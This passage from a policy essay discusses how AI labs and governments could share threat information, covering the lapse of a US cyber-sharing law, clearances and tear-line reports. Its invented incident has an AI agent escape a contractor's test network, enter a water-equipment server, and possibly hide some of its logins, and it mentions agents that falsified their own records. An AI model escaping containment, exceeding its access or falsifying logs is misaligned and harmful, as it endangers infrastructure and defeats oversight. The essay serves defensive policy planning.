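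The Act might also lapse on 11 December, when its latest extension runs out, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and companies went six weeks without its protections before Congress restored them. It lapsed again briefly in early 2026. A defence bill that has passed the House of Representatives would renew the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time.

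The Senate's 50 to 46 vote in July to begin debate on its own version fell short. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to address free speech, as the obstacle to an otherwise bipartisan renewal. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain after the Democrats' election victories. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Lawmakers were still negotiating on 30 November, and no further extension seems to have passed by early December, though Congress could approve another short one.

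Sources disagree about how much a lapse would matter. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the 2025 lapse had little effect on actual sharing, but industry associations told Congress that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, would be at risk without the Act. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telephone networks.

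Both views may be right. Banks and telephone companies have shared information for years and can keep doing so out of habit through a short gap in legal protection. A new centre for AI labs would have no such habit, and a lawyer might hesitate to let a client join when the protection could end the following week.

Competition law permits some cooperation between labs even without the Act. In 2014 the two federal competition authorities said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information need not be a problem. Labs could probably compare malicious code at an emergency meeting, but jointly deciding to hold back their models would be legally riskier. Each lab could instead decide alone after hearing the evidence, or the government could make the decision.

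Export controls also make it harder to share biological findings. Hersman warns that a lab could face civil or criminal penalties for passing on controlled weapons-related information, which makes it safer for the lab to say nothing. She thinks Congress may need to change the law.

Seeing classified evidence also requires a security clearance. Investigators look into a person's background, including finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and employment, and the process can include a polygraph test. The company needs its own clearance. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and to include only US citizens, which would exclude many of the people who understand the models best.

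Officials can get around this in two ways. They can admit someone to a single secret for a single purpose, or they can write a "tear line" report, in which everything below a marked line is safe to share. The text above the line might describe an intercepted message, while the text below it names only the server a company should block.

### Three days at a shared contractor

An invented incident shows how the designs would differ. Suppose one contractor tests AI models' hacking skills for three developers. Labs A and B are American, and lab C is a French company that lets anyone download its models. At 09:00 on a Monday, an engineer at the contractor sees that an agent running lab A's unreleased model has left the test network. Since Sunday evening, the agent has been logging in to a server that a pump manufacturer uses to maintain equipment at 30 water companies.

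The engineer stops the test. If the contractor's network settings are to blame, the tests for labs B and C have the same fault.

The table assumes that the contractor and both American labs belong to whichever centre exists. The times are guesses, but the order of events follows from who needs permission to tell whom.

| Time | With only a sharing centre | With only a fusion centre |
|---|---|---|
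| Monday 10:00 | contractor calls the duty desk | contractor calls the duty desk |
| Monday 11:00 | centre tells members which network setting to check | officials decide whether the case belongs to them |
| Monday 12:00 | lab B finds the fault and stops its tests | lab A's two cleared employees travel to a secure room |
| Monday 14:00 | manufacturer disconnects its server | officials begin to examine the case |
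| Monday 17:00 | analysts collect logs | officials approve an unclassified warning to lab B and the manufacturer |
| Monday 18:00 | analysts collect logs | lab B stops its tests and the manufacturer disconnects its server |
| Tuesday 09:00 | logs show 47 logins, of which lab A's records explain 41 | same |
| Tuesday 13:00 | analysts suspect the agent of hiding the other six | an intelligence analyst links the six to a foreign spy service |
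| Tuesday 16:00 | still unexplained | tear-line report warns of a second intruder |
| Wednesday 09:00 | members compare records | members compare records |
| Wednesday 15:00 | report on the cause and repair, with six logins unexplained | report on the cause and repair, and on both intruders |

The sharing centre gets the warning to lab B six hours sooner because nothing in it is secret. On Tuesday its analysts have good reason to suspect the agent, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified small parts of their own records. But they cannot learn about the spies, and the manufacturer might reconnect its server on Thursday with an intruder still inside.

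A sharing centre with a few security-cleared analysts on call would do better than either body alone. It could send the first warning on Monday morning and pass the six logins to the intelligence agencies on Tuesday. Someone would also have to invite an evaluator, who could spend Wednesday checking that agents can no longer escape the repaired network. If New York's 72-hour limit applied and ran from when the engineer noticed the problem, lab A could attach Wednesday's findings to its report, due at 09:00 on Thursday.

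Lab C belongs to neither centre, so it would learn of the fault only if the contractor told it. The contractor's lawyers would first have to check whether its contract with lab A allows that. In July, Irregular was able to notify several labs about a similar fault, but only after a lab had found it.

The most useful step under Zhang and colleagues' proposals would have come earlier. Tests might have shown that lab A's model had crossed a threshold for hacking, which would have required the company to keep it on a network without internet access. That might have prevented the agent's break-in, but it would not have revealed the spies.

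A lapse in the 2015 Act would do the most damage on Monday morning, when Lab A's lawyers might ask to read the warning before it went out. If they took until the evening, the sharing centre would lose its speed advantage.

### Objections and replies

Each new member adds another way for secrets to leak. Word of Anthropic's lattice result spread within ten days after it went to reviewers, and a central body would hold the secrets of many labs. Gekker and colleagues accept this and want the centre to protect its own systems as a high-value target.

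Short deadlines also make secrecy easier. If members fix a network setting in three days, they need to keep it secret only until then, and the centre could then delete the details. This argument is weaker for biological methods, which may stay dangerous for decades.

Large labs might run the centre for their own benefit. David Sacks makes a similar complaint in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), where he calls the audits and risk assessments that Amodei wants "regulatory capture", with fixed costs that big labs can absorb and small developers can't. Membership fees or seats on a governing board could also favour large labs. The centre could base its fees on revenue and send urgent warnings to non-members for free. It would be harder to stop the largest labs from shaping the agenda, since they will usually have the most to report.

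A government host would also bring problems. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the renamed CAISI have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A lab that had fallen out with the White House, as Anthropic did in June, might hesitate to share its worst news with such a host. Hersman's rule against using a lab's information to punish the lab would help only if the lab trusted officials to follow it.

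The exclusion of foreign and open-model developers seems the most serious objection, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Lab C might therefore need an early warning more than lab A. Hersman replies that a fully international body would take too long to negotiate, so she would start with an American centre and connect it to partners such as UK AISI. Her approach is reasonable for classified evidence, but most of Monday's warning was not classified, and an American centre could have sent it to Paris at 11:00.

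A meeting would slow the response if people waited for it before acting, which is why the engineer in the example stops the test before calling anyone. Setting up the centre is likely to take longer than any meeting, because clearances and new laws take so long, so Hersman would accept stopgaps. The labs, their contractors and a few agencies could exchange their duty officers' telephone numbers, agree on a one-page warning form, and rehearse the first morning without waiting for Congress.
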